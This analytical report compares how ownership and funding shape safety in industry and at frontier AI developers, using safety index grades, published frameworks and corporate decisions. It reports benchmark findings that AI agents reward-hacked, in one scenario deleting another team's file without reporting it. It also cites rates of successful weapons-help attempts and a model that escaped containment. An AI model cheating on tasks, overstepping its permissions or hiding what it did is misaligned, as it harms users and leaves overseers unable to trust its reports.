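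This incentive can be strong. Suppose a reactor earns $700,000 a day and a serious malfunction would close it for 60 days, costing $42 million. A $2 million maintenance program that reduces the yearly chance of such a closure from 10% to 2% saves $3.4 million on average, so the owner will pay for it. Suppose a different program, costing $1 million, would halve the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 20,000. It saves society $5 million on average, but it saves an owner with assets of $2 billion only $100,000. As in Shavell's model, the owner will not pay for it unless a regulator requires it.

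Hausman's data concern the first kind of safety. Nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly, so Hausman assumes that plants with fewer everyday problems are also less likely to have a catastrophe. Hausman adds that the result depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that it might not hold at a plant about to shut permanently, because the owner has few future profits to protect.

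Even the everyday improvement is uncertain. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and without 2008 and 2009 it could have been due to chance. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The safest reading is that the sales did not make these plants noticeably more dangerous, even though output rose substantially at the same time.

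### Why the results differ

Private-equity funds want profit just as much when they buy a nursing home as when they buy a factory. The difference is probably in how much a safety failure costs them.

| Harm | Who suffers it | Who can detect it | What it costs the owner | After the change of owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in nursing homes | Frail patients | Hard for anyone, because many patients are already ill | Little, because patients choose by distance and public programs pay | Up 11% |
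| Workplace injuries | Employees | Employees, and inspectors who read the injury log | Lost work, higher wages, fines | Down 11% to 15% at listed companies |
| Reactor malfunctions | Mostly the owner, unless there is a disaster | The regulator | Lost sales while the reactor is closed | No clear rise, perhaps a fall |

When a machine crushes a worker's hand, the cause is obvious, the factory stops, and an inspector may arrive. But the family of an 85-year-old who dies two months after leaving a nursing home usually cannot know whether an extra hour of daily care would have prevented the death. Gupta and colleagues needed millions of records to detect the pattern in such deaths.

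Three industries are too few to prove this explanation, because they differ in many other ways, but evidence from nursing homes gives it some support. Quality declined mainly at homes that earned an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare, where residents were least likely to be paying for their own care. Gupta and colleagues also cite research by Ashvin Gandhi, YoungJun Song and Prabhava Upadrashta, who found that private-equity owners increased nursing staff where strong competition meant customers could leave, and reduced it elsewhere.

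Restaurants also fit this pattern. Shai Bernstein and Albert Sheen (2016), cited by Cohn and colleagues, found fewer health violations at restaurants after private-equity firms bought them. Inspectors check the parts of the kitchen that diners cannot see, and many American cities publish the results.

### State owners and political connections

According to official statistics from the early 2000s, China's small township and village coal mines had several times as many deaths per million tons of coal as its large state-owned mines. But the state mines also had better machinery, while many of the small ones operated illegally and relied on digging by hand. The difference in death rates therefore doesn't show whether state ownership itself made mines safer. Debt may also have mattered. Huihua Nie and Huainan Zhao (2015), whose work Cohn and Wardlaw cite, found more deaths at Chinese coal-mining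 companies with heavier debts.

The state's role as a regulator has been easier to study because China changed who supervised the mines. Ruixue Jia and Huihua Nie (2017) found that death rates were higher when the central government left mine safety to the provinces, and that the increase was larger where officials and mine owners could collude more easily. A local government that depends on a mine for taxes and jobs loses a lot by closing it, even if it owns no shares.

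Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang (2015) studied political connections in several dangerous Chinese industries, counting a company as connected if one of its senior managers had held a high government post. The worker death rate at connected companies was two to three times that at other companies. The pattern also appeared when the same company gained or lost a connection, so the kind of company that hires former officials cannot fully explain it.

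In years without a fatal accident, inspectors reported fewer major violations at connected companies. After a fatal accident, this advantage disappeared. Connections therefore seem to have helped companies more in avoiding the cost of following safety rules before an accident than in escaping punishment after one. The link was weaker in provinces where officials had to meet safety targets to win promotion.

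That last result matches the earlier example of an official choosing between Careful and Fast. Connected companies still had powerful friends in those provinces, but the friends had more to lose from an accident. A city that invests in a local AI developer may likewise supervise it leniently if its leaders' careers depend on producing a champion, and more strictly if their careers also depend on preventing harm. A target for preventing harm would be hard to write, because officials can't count the disasters an AI model nearly caused the way they count miners' deaths.

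State ownership looks better in research on the environment. Po-Hsuan Hsu, Hao Liang and Pedro Matos (2023) studied listed companies in dozens of countries and found that state-owned ones engaged more with environmental issues, especially in the energy industry and in emerging economies. This would make sense if governments care about pollution that private shareholders can ignore. However, environmental ratings depend heavily on a company's policies and on what it chooses to report, so a state-owned company may score well for publishing a plan to reduce its emissions even if it does not carry out the plan.

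Governments can also change how a company behaves without selling it. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, describes Indian states that transferred their power plants to separate companies with independent managers while keeping full ownership. Unplanned outages at the coal-fired plants fell by 25%. The improvement came from changing the managers' incentives, though an outage is a failure of reliability rather than a danger to the public.

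### What is missing for startups and AI

There appears to be no published study of injuries or regulatory violations at venture-backed companies. Salespeople at Zenefits sold insurance without licenses, but that is one case, and nobody has shown that such conduct is more common at companies with venture money. The closest evidence comes from the private companies in Cohn and colleagues' study, where injuries did not clearly change after a private-equity fund bought the company. But private-equity funds buy established businesses, few of which have much in common with a software startup.

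Researchers could do such a study by matching government inspection records, which are public and name each workplace, to a list of venture-backed companies and comparing violations before and after each funding round. It would work best for startups that make batteries, drones or medical devices. It would work less well for AI developers, because a company with an excellent record on workplace injuries could still release a dangerous model.

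A similar study of frontier AI developers would first face the problem of having too few incidents. Rose had nearly 1,000 airline accidents and could only just detect an effect of 7%. If nine frontier developers each caused one serious incident a year, there would be 90 incidents after ten years. If an economist divided the developers by source of funding into two equally active groups, the incidents would have to split about 55 to 35, a difference of more than 50%, before chance became an unlikely explanation. The economist would still have to rule out every other difference between the groups.

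Incident counts might also be misleading. Developers choose whether to disclose many of their models' failures, much as airlines chose which incidents to report. A developer with money to spare may look harder for problems and publish more of them, and so appear less safe than a poorer rival that does not look.

The findings about scarce money also don't carry over directly to AI. Most frontier developers lose money or have done so recently, but a developer with $100 billion in the bank can afford a safety team however large its losses. It resembles Rose's largest airlines more than the small ones. The findings apply better to developers with little cash, or to any developer that must keep paying for computing after investors have lost interest. A safety team would then be an obvious place to cut spending, because its benefits are slow to appear.

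The nursing homes are probably the closest parallel in one respect, because quality is hard to observe. A customer can tell within minutes whether a model writes good code, but not whether its developer spent two weeks or two months searching for dangerous abilities. The homes kept up medical care for their sickest patients but reduced the everyday help others received. A developer under pressure might similarly keep the tests whose results it publishes and cut slower research whose absence nobody outside the company would notice. Large business customers have more power than nursing-home patients, since they can run their own tests and switch to a rival, but they will mostly look for failures that would hurt them.

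AI developers have no equivalent of the regulator in Hausman's explanation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each reactor, keeps inspectors on site and can order a plant to close, so owners can lose income over a safety problem. No American agency licenses or inspects frontier models in this way. China's authorities can withdraw a model from public use, but their reviews focus largely on content. Without a credible threat of closure, AI developers would have a much weaker form of the incentive that may have kept profit-seeking reactor owners careful.

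Nearly all the victims in these studies were employees, customers or patients of the company that hurt them. They could quit, complain, go elsewhere or sue, though many did not. People harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have heard of the developer. They are most like the neighbors of a nuclear plant, but the disaster those neighbors fear is the one outcome Hausman could not measure.

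## Frontier developers compared by who funds them

Accidents are too rare to be a useful basis for comparing AI developers, so researchers compare the safety tests each developer runs, the safety promises it publishes, the people it assigns to preventing accidents and the behavior of its models. Much of this information comes from the developers themselves, and none of it directly measures external harm.

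### How the AI Safety Index grades developers

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The newest edition, published in July, has grades for nine developers, including Meta and Alibaba, which build AI models alongside much larger businesses. It has no grades for MiniMax or Moonshot.

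The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six areas, such as tests for dangerous abilities, whistleblower protections and each company's record of harm. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, from A+ (4.3) to F (0), and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six results. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33.

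The experts relied mainly on public information, so a developer that does good safety work in private will get a poor grade. The institute also sent every developer a survey. The five that answered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu) all scored higher than the four that did not, though Zhipu beat Alibaba by only 0.01. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, and the answers provide evidence for other indicators. Developers that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer, so the Index cannot fully separate safety from openness.

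Two other indicators complicate a comparison by funding. Developers earn credit on one for a legal structure that puts safety above profit, such as Anthropic's trust, so the grades already depend slightly on ownership. They earn credit on the other for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which is as much a political position as a safety practice. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a small gap between two developers' grades is larger than the disagreements among the experts.

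### Published frameworks and tests

In a safety framework, a developer explains which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had each published one, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Zhipu had not.

Whether a developer has a framework follows nationality rather than funding. American companies own all five developers with a framework and none of the four without one. The five include venture-backed companies, parts of large listed companies and a developer that its founder controls. If five frameworks were assigned at random among the nine developers, the chance that all five would go to the American ones is 1 in 126. California law is a likely reason, since it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. However, Mistral had none even though the European Union also regulates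 advanced AI models.

Counting frameworks also gives weak ones the same weight as strong ones. The Index's experts considered xAI's framework effectively non-binding because nobody has clear authority to act on it. Few developers set numerical limits that outsiders could check.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that this voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. The four companies have very different owners and sources of money, but they compete with one another, and some now make a pause depend on what their rivals do. Competition therefore explains the retreat better than any one kind of funding.

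Chinese state funding does not rule out a risk management framework either. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote one with the consultancy Concordia AI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses it to assess AI models in seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and strategic deception. But the laboratory does not depend on selling models, so it is under less commercial pressure than Zhipu.

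Developers also differ in how much they publish about their tests. The Index's experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment and Meta a D+. They found little of substance to assess at Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral. None of the nine developers had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model could help people cause harm, and almost none had an independent review of its safety tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that results on responsible-AI benchmarks were rare for frontier models and that transparency declined in 2025.

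The length of testing would be a more direct measure of risk appetite. In a Future of Life Institute survey with choices from less than one week to more than five, two developers said the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester before release was more than two weeks. Two answers are too few to compare types of funding. Length is also an imperfect measure, because a tester with two weeks of full access may learn more than one with five weeks of limited access.

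### Safety staff and spending

When the institute asked developers how many technical employees worked mainly on safety research, only Zhipu gave a number, reporting "10+" people on a team that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting around a model's restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta only named teams. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, so it probably has far more safety researchers than Zhipu, but a ranking by disclosed staff would put Zhipu first.

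Outside estimates of safety staffing are rough. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people across the industry, too few to divide reliably among developers that use job titles differently.

Stock-market filings contain better financial figures, but they don't usually separate spending on safety from spending on other work. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, used listing documents to break down spending at MiniMax and Zhipu, but estimated Anthropic's spending partly from press reports.

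| Developer and period | Total spending | Computing for research and development | Computing to run models for users | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7bn | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $314m | 45% | 12% | 15% |
| Zhipu, first half of 2025 | $312m | 59% | 3% | 23% |

The staff figure for Anthropic is what remains after subtracting computing costs, so it probably includes other costs. Any safety tests are counted under research computing and the people who run them under staff costs, so neither is listed separately. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared MiniMax's and Zhipu's research computing with the amount they needed to train the models they released. The remaining research computing could include safety tests, but also failed experiments and trial runs of new products.

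Even if developers disclosed their safety budgets, analysts would have to choose between comparing amounts and comparing shares of total spending. If Anthropic and Zhipu each spent 5% of their 2025 budgets on safety, Anthropic would have spent $485 million and Zhipu about $31 million, assuming Zhipu's spending continued at the same rate. Shares are more useful for judging a developer's priorities, and amounts for judging how much research it can do.

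Shareholders may not demand such figures. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticized the filing for including little about AI's risks to people other than investors. A filing exists to inform investors, so a developer has little reason to itemize spending that protects outsiders unless regulators require it.

A developer's publications are another clue to its appetite for risk. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) collected the titles of developers' research papers and posts, and used one of Google's Gemini models to judge which ones concerned safety. This measure covers several developers and can show changes over time, but it counts a short post the same as a two-year project and leaves out research that a developer keeps secret. The study also warns against comparing Google DeepMind directly with OpenAI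 and Anthropic, because a list of papers is more complete than a selection of posts on a company's website.

### How often models cheat

A developer can publish a careful framework and still release a badly behaved model. On December 1, 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how models behave. One of its 17 benchmarks covers reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a good result instead of doing its task properly.

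Gray Swan tested 20 models as agents that carried out tasks on their own. It used 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. Open models from Nvidia, Zhipu and Moonshot were also among those that cheated most.

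These differences are hard to attribute to funding because Google's own models, all funded by Alphabet, vary widely. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest rate in the test. The gap between Neon and Flash is 88% of the gap between the best and worst models tested. Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper line, and 3.8 is an older version, so a model's size, age and training probably matter more here than who owns the developer.

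Customers also notice cheating, so a developer can reduce it to win business without caring about outsiders, as in Tsoy's model. Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against misuse come closer to measuring external harm, because few customers will pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%.

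Gray Swan has a financial interest in the industry it ranks. F4 Fund, an investment firm, says it supplies safety tests to leading developers before they release their flagship models. But the UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all of its own capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

### Does funding explain the pattern?

The table groups the nine developers by their main source of money or control as of June 2026, the cutoff for the Index's evidence. Most had mixed funding, so the groups are rough.

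| Main funding or control | Developer | Index grade, winter 2025 | Index grade and score, summer 2026 | Published framework | Selected cheating rates, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture and strategic money | Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | Yes | 4.1%, 4.1% |
| Venture and strategic money | OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | Yes | 0.8%, 1.1% |
| Venture and strategic money | Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | No | – |
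| Founder control | xAI | D | F (0.65) | Yes | 50.9% |
| Founder control | DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | No | – |
| Large listed parent | Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | Yes | 8.0%, 18.6%, 62.8% |
| Large listed parent | Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | Yes | – |
| Large listed parent | Alibaba | D− | D− (0.87) | No | – |
| Chinese state-linked money | Zhipu | D | D− (0.88) | No | Among the worst |

Venture and strategic investors backed both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring developer. Developers with this backing averaged 1.76, those with large listed parents 1.40, and those under founder control 0.56. Zhipu, the only developer in the state-linked group, scored 0.88.

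These averages look informative until one allows for chance. Statisticians often measure variation by how far each score is from the overall average, squared and added up. By that measure, the four funding groups account for 34% of the variation in the Index scores. But any division of nine developers into four groups will account for some of the variation. If the scores were shuffled at random, the average share would be

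(4 − 1)/(9 − 1) = 37.5%.

The funding groups therefore explain slightly less than random groups would on average. Meta could also belong in the founder group, because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes. Moving it there reduces the share to 27%.

Country explains the variation better. Dividing the developers into American, Chinese and French groups accounts for 53% of it, compared with 25% for random groups, though random shuffling would produce a pattern at least that strong about 7% of the time.

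Among Chinese developers, state-linked Zhipu scored almost the same as Alibaba, which has private shareholders, and both scored higher than DeepSeek. This is weak evidence against the idea that Chinese state money makes a developer less safe. MiniMax and Moonshot, which rely more on venture funds and technology companies, would have made a useful comparison.

The American scores sort more neatly by funder. The two developers with venture and strategic money come first, the two with large listed parents come next, and xAI comes last. This is only weak evidence that outside investors make developers safer than founders do, because five scores assigned at random to groups of two, two and one would separate this neatly, in some order, one time in five.

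Founders' beliefs could also explain why Anthropic and Mistral scored so differently with similar kinds of investors. In its survey answers, Anthropic said it began as a safety research lab, while the Index criticizes Mistral's leaders for playing down the dangers of frontier AI. Anthropic may have attracted investors who accepted its concern about safety, in which case its funding reflects its attitude to risk rather than shaping it. Beliefs don't fully explain the scores either, since Elon Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for years and xAI still received a failing grade.

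The developers' grades track their age more closely than their funding. All three failing developers were founded in 2023, and the other six are older. A young company has had less time to build a safety team and write down its procedures. Size may also matter, because a framework takes about as much work to write for a company of 500 employees as for one of 50,000. But xAI scored lower than Zhipu even though its parent, SpaceX, had far more money.

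Someone who checks enough possible explanations will find one that fits well by luck. The usual remedy is a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, but nine developers are too few for this. A regression with three variables for funding type, two for country and one each for age, size and founders' beliefs would have nine unknowns, including the constant term, for nine scores. It could fit even random scores perfectly.

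The Index's 37 indicators all describe the same nine companies, so adding more indicators would not solve this problem. Gray Swan's 20 models are not independent cases either, because models from one developer share its staff, methods and owners.

### When one developer's funding changes

Following one developer through a change in funding avoids some of these problems, because its country and usually its founders stay the same. But grades also change when funding does not. Meta failed the 2024 edition of the Index, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Its grade then rose to a D in winter 2025 and a D+ in summer 2026, with the same founder in control throughout.

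Zhipu is the only developer that the Index graded both before and after a stock-market listing. Evidence collection for the winter edition ended on November 8, 2025, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Safety*. Zhipu listed in January 2026, and its grade then fell from D to D−. But DeepSeek, which had not yet completed its first outside funding round, fell from D to F over the same period. Of the eight developers in both editions, four received lower grades, three stayed the same and only Meta improved, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary.

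The summer edition also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and the grading panel gained a member. Zhipu's lower grade might reflect its listing, stricter grading or developments across the industry.

Both of DeepSeek's grades predate the June 2026 investment. The Index normally appears twice a year, so the next edition should include the first grade since then. If DeepSeek publishes a framework after the investment, its new investors may have asked for one, but it may also have had more money to hire people, or new rules to follow. Another F would be just as hard to interpret, since the commercial investors reportedly have no votes.

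MiniMax has no Index grade from before or after its January listing. Its prospectus gives research and computing costs from before the listing, and later accounts can show whether these grow faster or slower under public shareholders. The accounts will not show a change in safety spending unless MiniMax reports that spending separately.

By December 5, 2026, Anthropic had been a listed company for just over two weeks, too short a time to expect a measurable change. Its Index grades and 4.1% cheating rates describe models or practices from before the listing, so they can serve as a baseline. A difference in later models might still come from new training methods rather than new shareholders.

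Job postings may provide an earlier signal. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI, which has yet to go public, can be the comparison. Suppose the share of postings for safety roles fell from 10% to 7% at Anthropic after its stock market listing, and from 10% to 9% at OpenAI over the same months. The extra two-point fall at Anthropic might then be due to the stock market listing.

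That calculation works only if the two companies would otherwise have changed in the same way. It would also miss anything Anthropic changed while preparing to list. A job posting does not show whether the company filled the job or how much computing power the new employee received. With only two companies, a single large hiring drive at either one could produce the same two-point difference.

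## Cases in which funding and caution came into conflict

The history of a single decision can sometimes show what each party wanted, whereas comparing nine developers cannot separate the effect of funding from other factors. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI have all made decisions since 2023 in which money and caution seemed to conflict. Much of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from leaked messages and unnamed sources, and the people involved often had several motives. A financial explanation is therefore convincing only if it fits the evidence better than the best non-financial one.

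### OpenAI's board and the return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, whom they accused of not being "consistently candid" with them. The four were chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. As directors of a nonprofit, their duty was to its mission, and investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

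Investors wanted Altman back. The venture firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation in a sale earlier that year. The purchase was unlikely to go ahead if OpenAI collapsed.

The directors negotiated over the weekend but on Sunday night hired a new chief executive, Emmett Shear. Within hours, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Even Sutskever signed it. Microsoft promised to match the employees' pay. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner and McCauley left the board, and the share sale went ahead over the following months.

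A comment on the 2024 forum post *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* describes Microsoft's power over OpenAI as informal. Microsoft could not overrule the board, but it could credibly threaten to hire OpenAI's staff and rebuild its products. OpenAI also had to consider future investors, who would look at how it had treated existing ones.

The employees' motives are harder to judge. Most of them stood to gain from the share sale, but many also admired Altman, and the board had barely explained its decision. Some may have signed because their colleagues had. Microsoft's offer also made leaving less risky, so an employee could have signed without considering the share sale.

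It is doubtful that the directors dismissed Altman to slow OpenAI down. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in him, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the dismissal. Toner, one of the directors, later accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about safety processes, among other things. The episode is therefore poor evidence that investors defeated an attempt at caution, but it does suggest that a board with full legal authority can lose to a funder and staff who are able to leave together. A board that tried to stop a profitable release might face the same threat.

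### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Within a year, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. When Leike left, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

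The 20% promise was less generous than it sounded because it covered only computing power OpenAI had already secured. If that was 100 units a year and capacity then doubled every year, OpenAI would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units over four years. A team that received 20 units each year would get 80 of those, or about 5%. If the promise meant 20 units spread over the four years, the team's share would be about 1%. Fortune reported that people at OpenAI disagreed about how to calculate the 20%.

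No account of the episode describes an investor asking OpenAI to break its promise. Investors influenced the outcome indirectly, since they valued OpenAI largely for products such as ChatGPT that needed the same chips. But chips were also scarce throughout the company, and the team had no agreed measure by which to enforce the promise. The team also lost its most powerful advocate when Sutskever stopped working normally after the November crisis.

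The conflict between products and safety remains despite these explanations. When every team wants more chips, managers show their priorities by which requests they refuse. But OpenAI may also have refused requests from researchers with other long-term projects, and outsiders can't tell without its internal records whether it treated safety research worse than those projects.

### Why Anthropic accepted Gulf money

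When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, CNBC reported. A company linked to an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund bought a large part of the stake.

In July 2025, Wired published a leaked message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Amodei wrote that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He admitted that the investment could enrich dictators, but thought that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

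Amodei also worried that an investor with no formal power could still gain influence if the developer hoped for more of its money later. To limit this risk, he sought purely financial investments, which he considered less dangerous than building large data centers in the Gulf. The Qatar Investment Authority joined a $13 billion Anthropic round that September, and MGX invested the following year.

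Amodei wanted Gulf money to pay for chips, but also to gain influence over safety. He thinks a leading developer can get its rivals to copy good safety practices, for instance because researchers prefer to work for a responsible company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls this a "Race to the Top" and acknowledges that it works better for a company in the lead, even though being ahead also speeds up the field.

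The problem with this argument is that it would justify nearly any investment that kept Anthropic ahead, as long as the investor did not interfere with safety. No public evidence shows that the Qatari fund or MGX has interfered to speed up or delay a release. The principle that Anthropic gave up concerned who should profit from AI, not how long to test a model.

### Anthropic's revised promise to pause

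Amodei also argued in his message that Anthropic could want every AI company to refuse Gulf money and still accept it if its rivals were taking it. Seven months later, Anthropic applied similar reasoning to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models become more dangerous. Since 2023, Anthropic had committed under the policy to pause training if it could not implement the required safeguards. On February 24, 2026, it replaced that commitment with a weaker one that depends partly on whether it is ahead of its rivals. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

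Anthropic had closed a $30 billion funding round twelve days before the change. The opinion piece *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes the timing but does not accuse investors of demanding the change. It argues that nobody forced Anthropic, because competition had made the promise a disadvantage and the company's reasoning was sound on its own terms.

The timing is less revealing than it looks because Anthropic was raising money for so much of the year.

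| Date in 2026 | Financing | Decision about safety |
|---|---|---|
| February 12 | $30bn round closes | |
| February 24 | | Drops the promise to pause on its own |
| Late February | | Refuses to remove limits on military use of Claude |
| May 28 | $65bn round announced | |
| June 1 | Confidential application to list | |
| Early September | Preparing its public filing | Makes its safeguards interrupt users less often |
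| Mid-September | Preparing its public filing | Amodei calls for slower AI development |
| October 26 | Public filing | |
| November 19 | Trading begins | |
| November 30 | | Announces a training delay |

About 57% of the days from January through November fell within 30 days of one of the dated financing events. If Anthropic had timed its safety decisions at random, more than half of them would therefore still have looked suspiciously close to a fundraising date.

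The table also includes decisions that went against Anthropic's financial interests. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* reports that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after Amodei refused to remove safeguards from its model. Anthropic refused in the same week that it weakened its promise to pause. Competition explains both decisions better than a general willingness to please investors. A pause would have let rivals overtake Anthropic, while refusing the Pentagon lost it customers but did not stop it from training better models.

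The September change to Anthropic's safeguards fits a financial explanation better. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports Anthropic's announcement that users would see 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions, and that some would see about 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity. Axios called this a "commercially friendly note" from a company about to publish its prospectus. OpenAI, which was further from listing, was limiting the release of its new Astra model at the time.

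A safeguard that interrupts a nurse asking about drug doses protects nobody. If most of the interventions that the new safeguards no longer make were false alarms, Anthropic pleased its customers without making its models more dangerous. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many harmful requests the old and new safeguards each let through. OpenAI also had its own reason for caution, since one of its models had recently escaped containment in what Axios calls the Hugging Face incident.

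### A delay announced to new shareholders

In June, SAN predicted that a listed Anthropic might face angry investors if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot and analysts concluded that Anthropic was too slow. A small test of how shareholders would react to caution came on November 30, Anthropic's seventh day of trading, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.

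Amodei wrote that Anthropic needed the pause in pretraining mainly to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this a "very substantial" delay because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to work that included alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

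Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, adding roughly $250 billion to the company's value. This does not show that shareholders rewarded the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq index rose 1.45% on the same day and that Anthropic's shares had already gained almost 11% the previous Friday. Investors were also expecting a cybersecurity announcement from the company, and stock analysts were publishing their first ratings, which were mostly favorable.

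Investors may have thought the delay would cost them little. Ygal Arounian, an analyst at Wedbush, did not expect the delay to affect revenue materially unless Anthropic extended it, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). Arounian added that Anthropic's record had already led investors to expect short delays.

Some shareholders may already have known about this delay. Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus that it delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to guard against the theft of its weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that this was the delay Amodei announced, but the length and the reason match. If it was, Anthropic decided on the delay before it had public shareholders and warned them of the possible cost before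 they bought shares. The rise on November 30 would then be even weaker evidence of how investors feel about caution.

Protecting the weights also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. A thief who copied them would get a model that Anthropic had spent heavily to build, and could use it without Anthropic's safeguards. Owners and outsiders would both lose, so a profit-seeking shareholder could support this part of the delay. A delay to address a danger that threatened only outsiders would be a better test of shareholders' tolerance for caution.

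The delay also slowed AI development very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six-week delay. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued the research that improves later models.

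Lifland expects more from another step that Anthropic announced at the same time. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Both estimates are very uncertain. They suggest that the number of days a developer waits is a poor measure of its caution, because much depends on what it keeps doing in the meantime.

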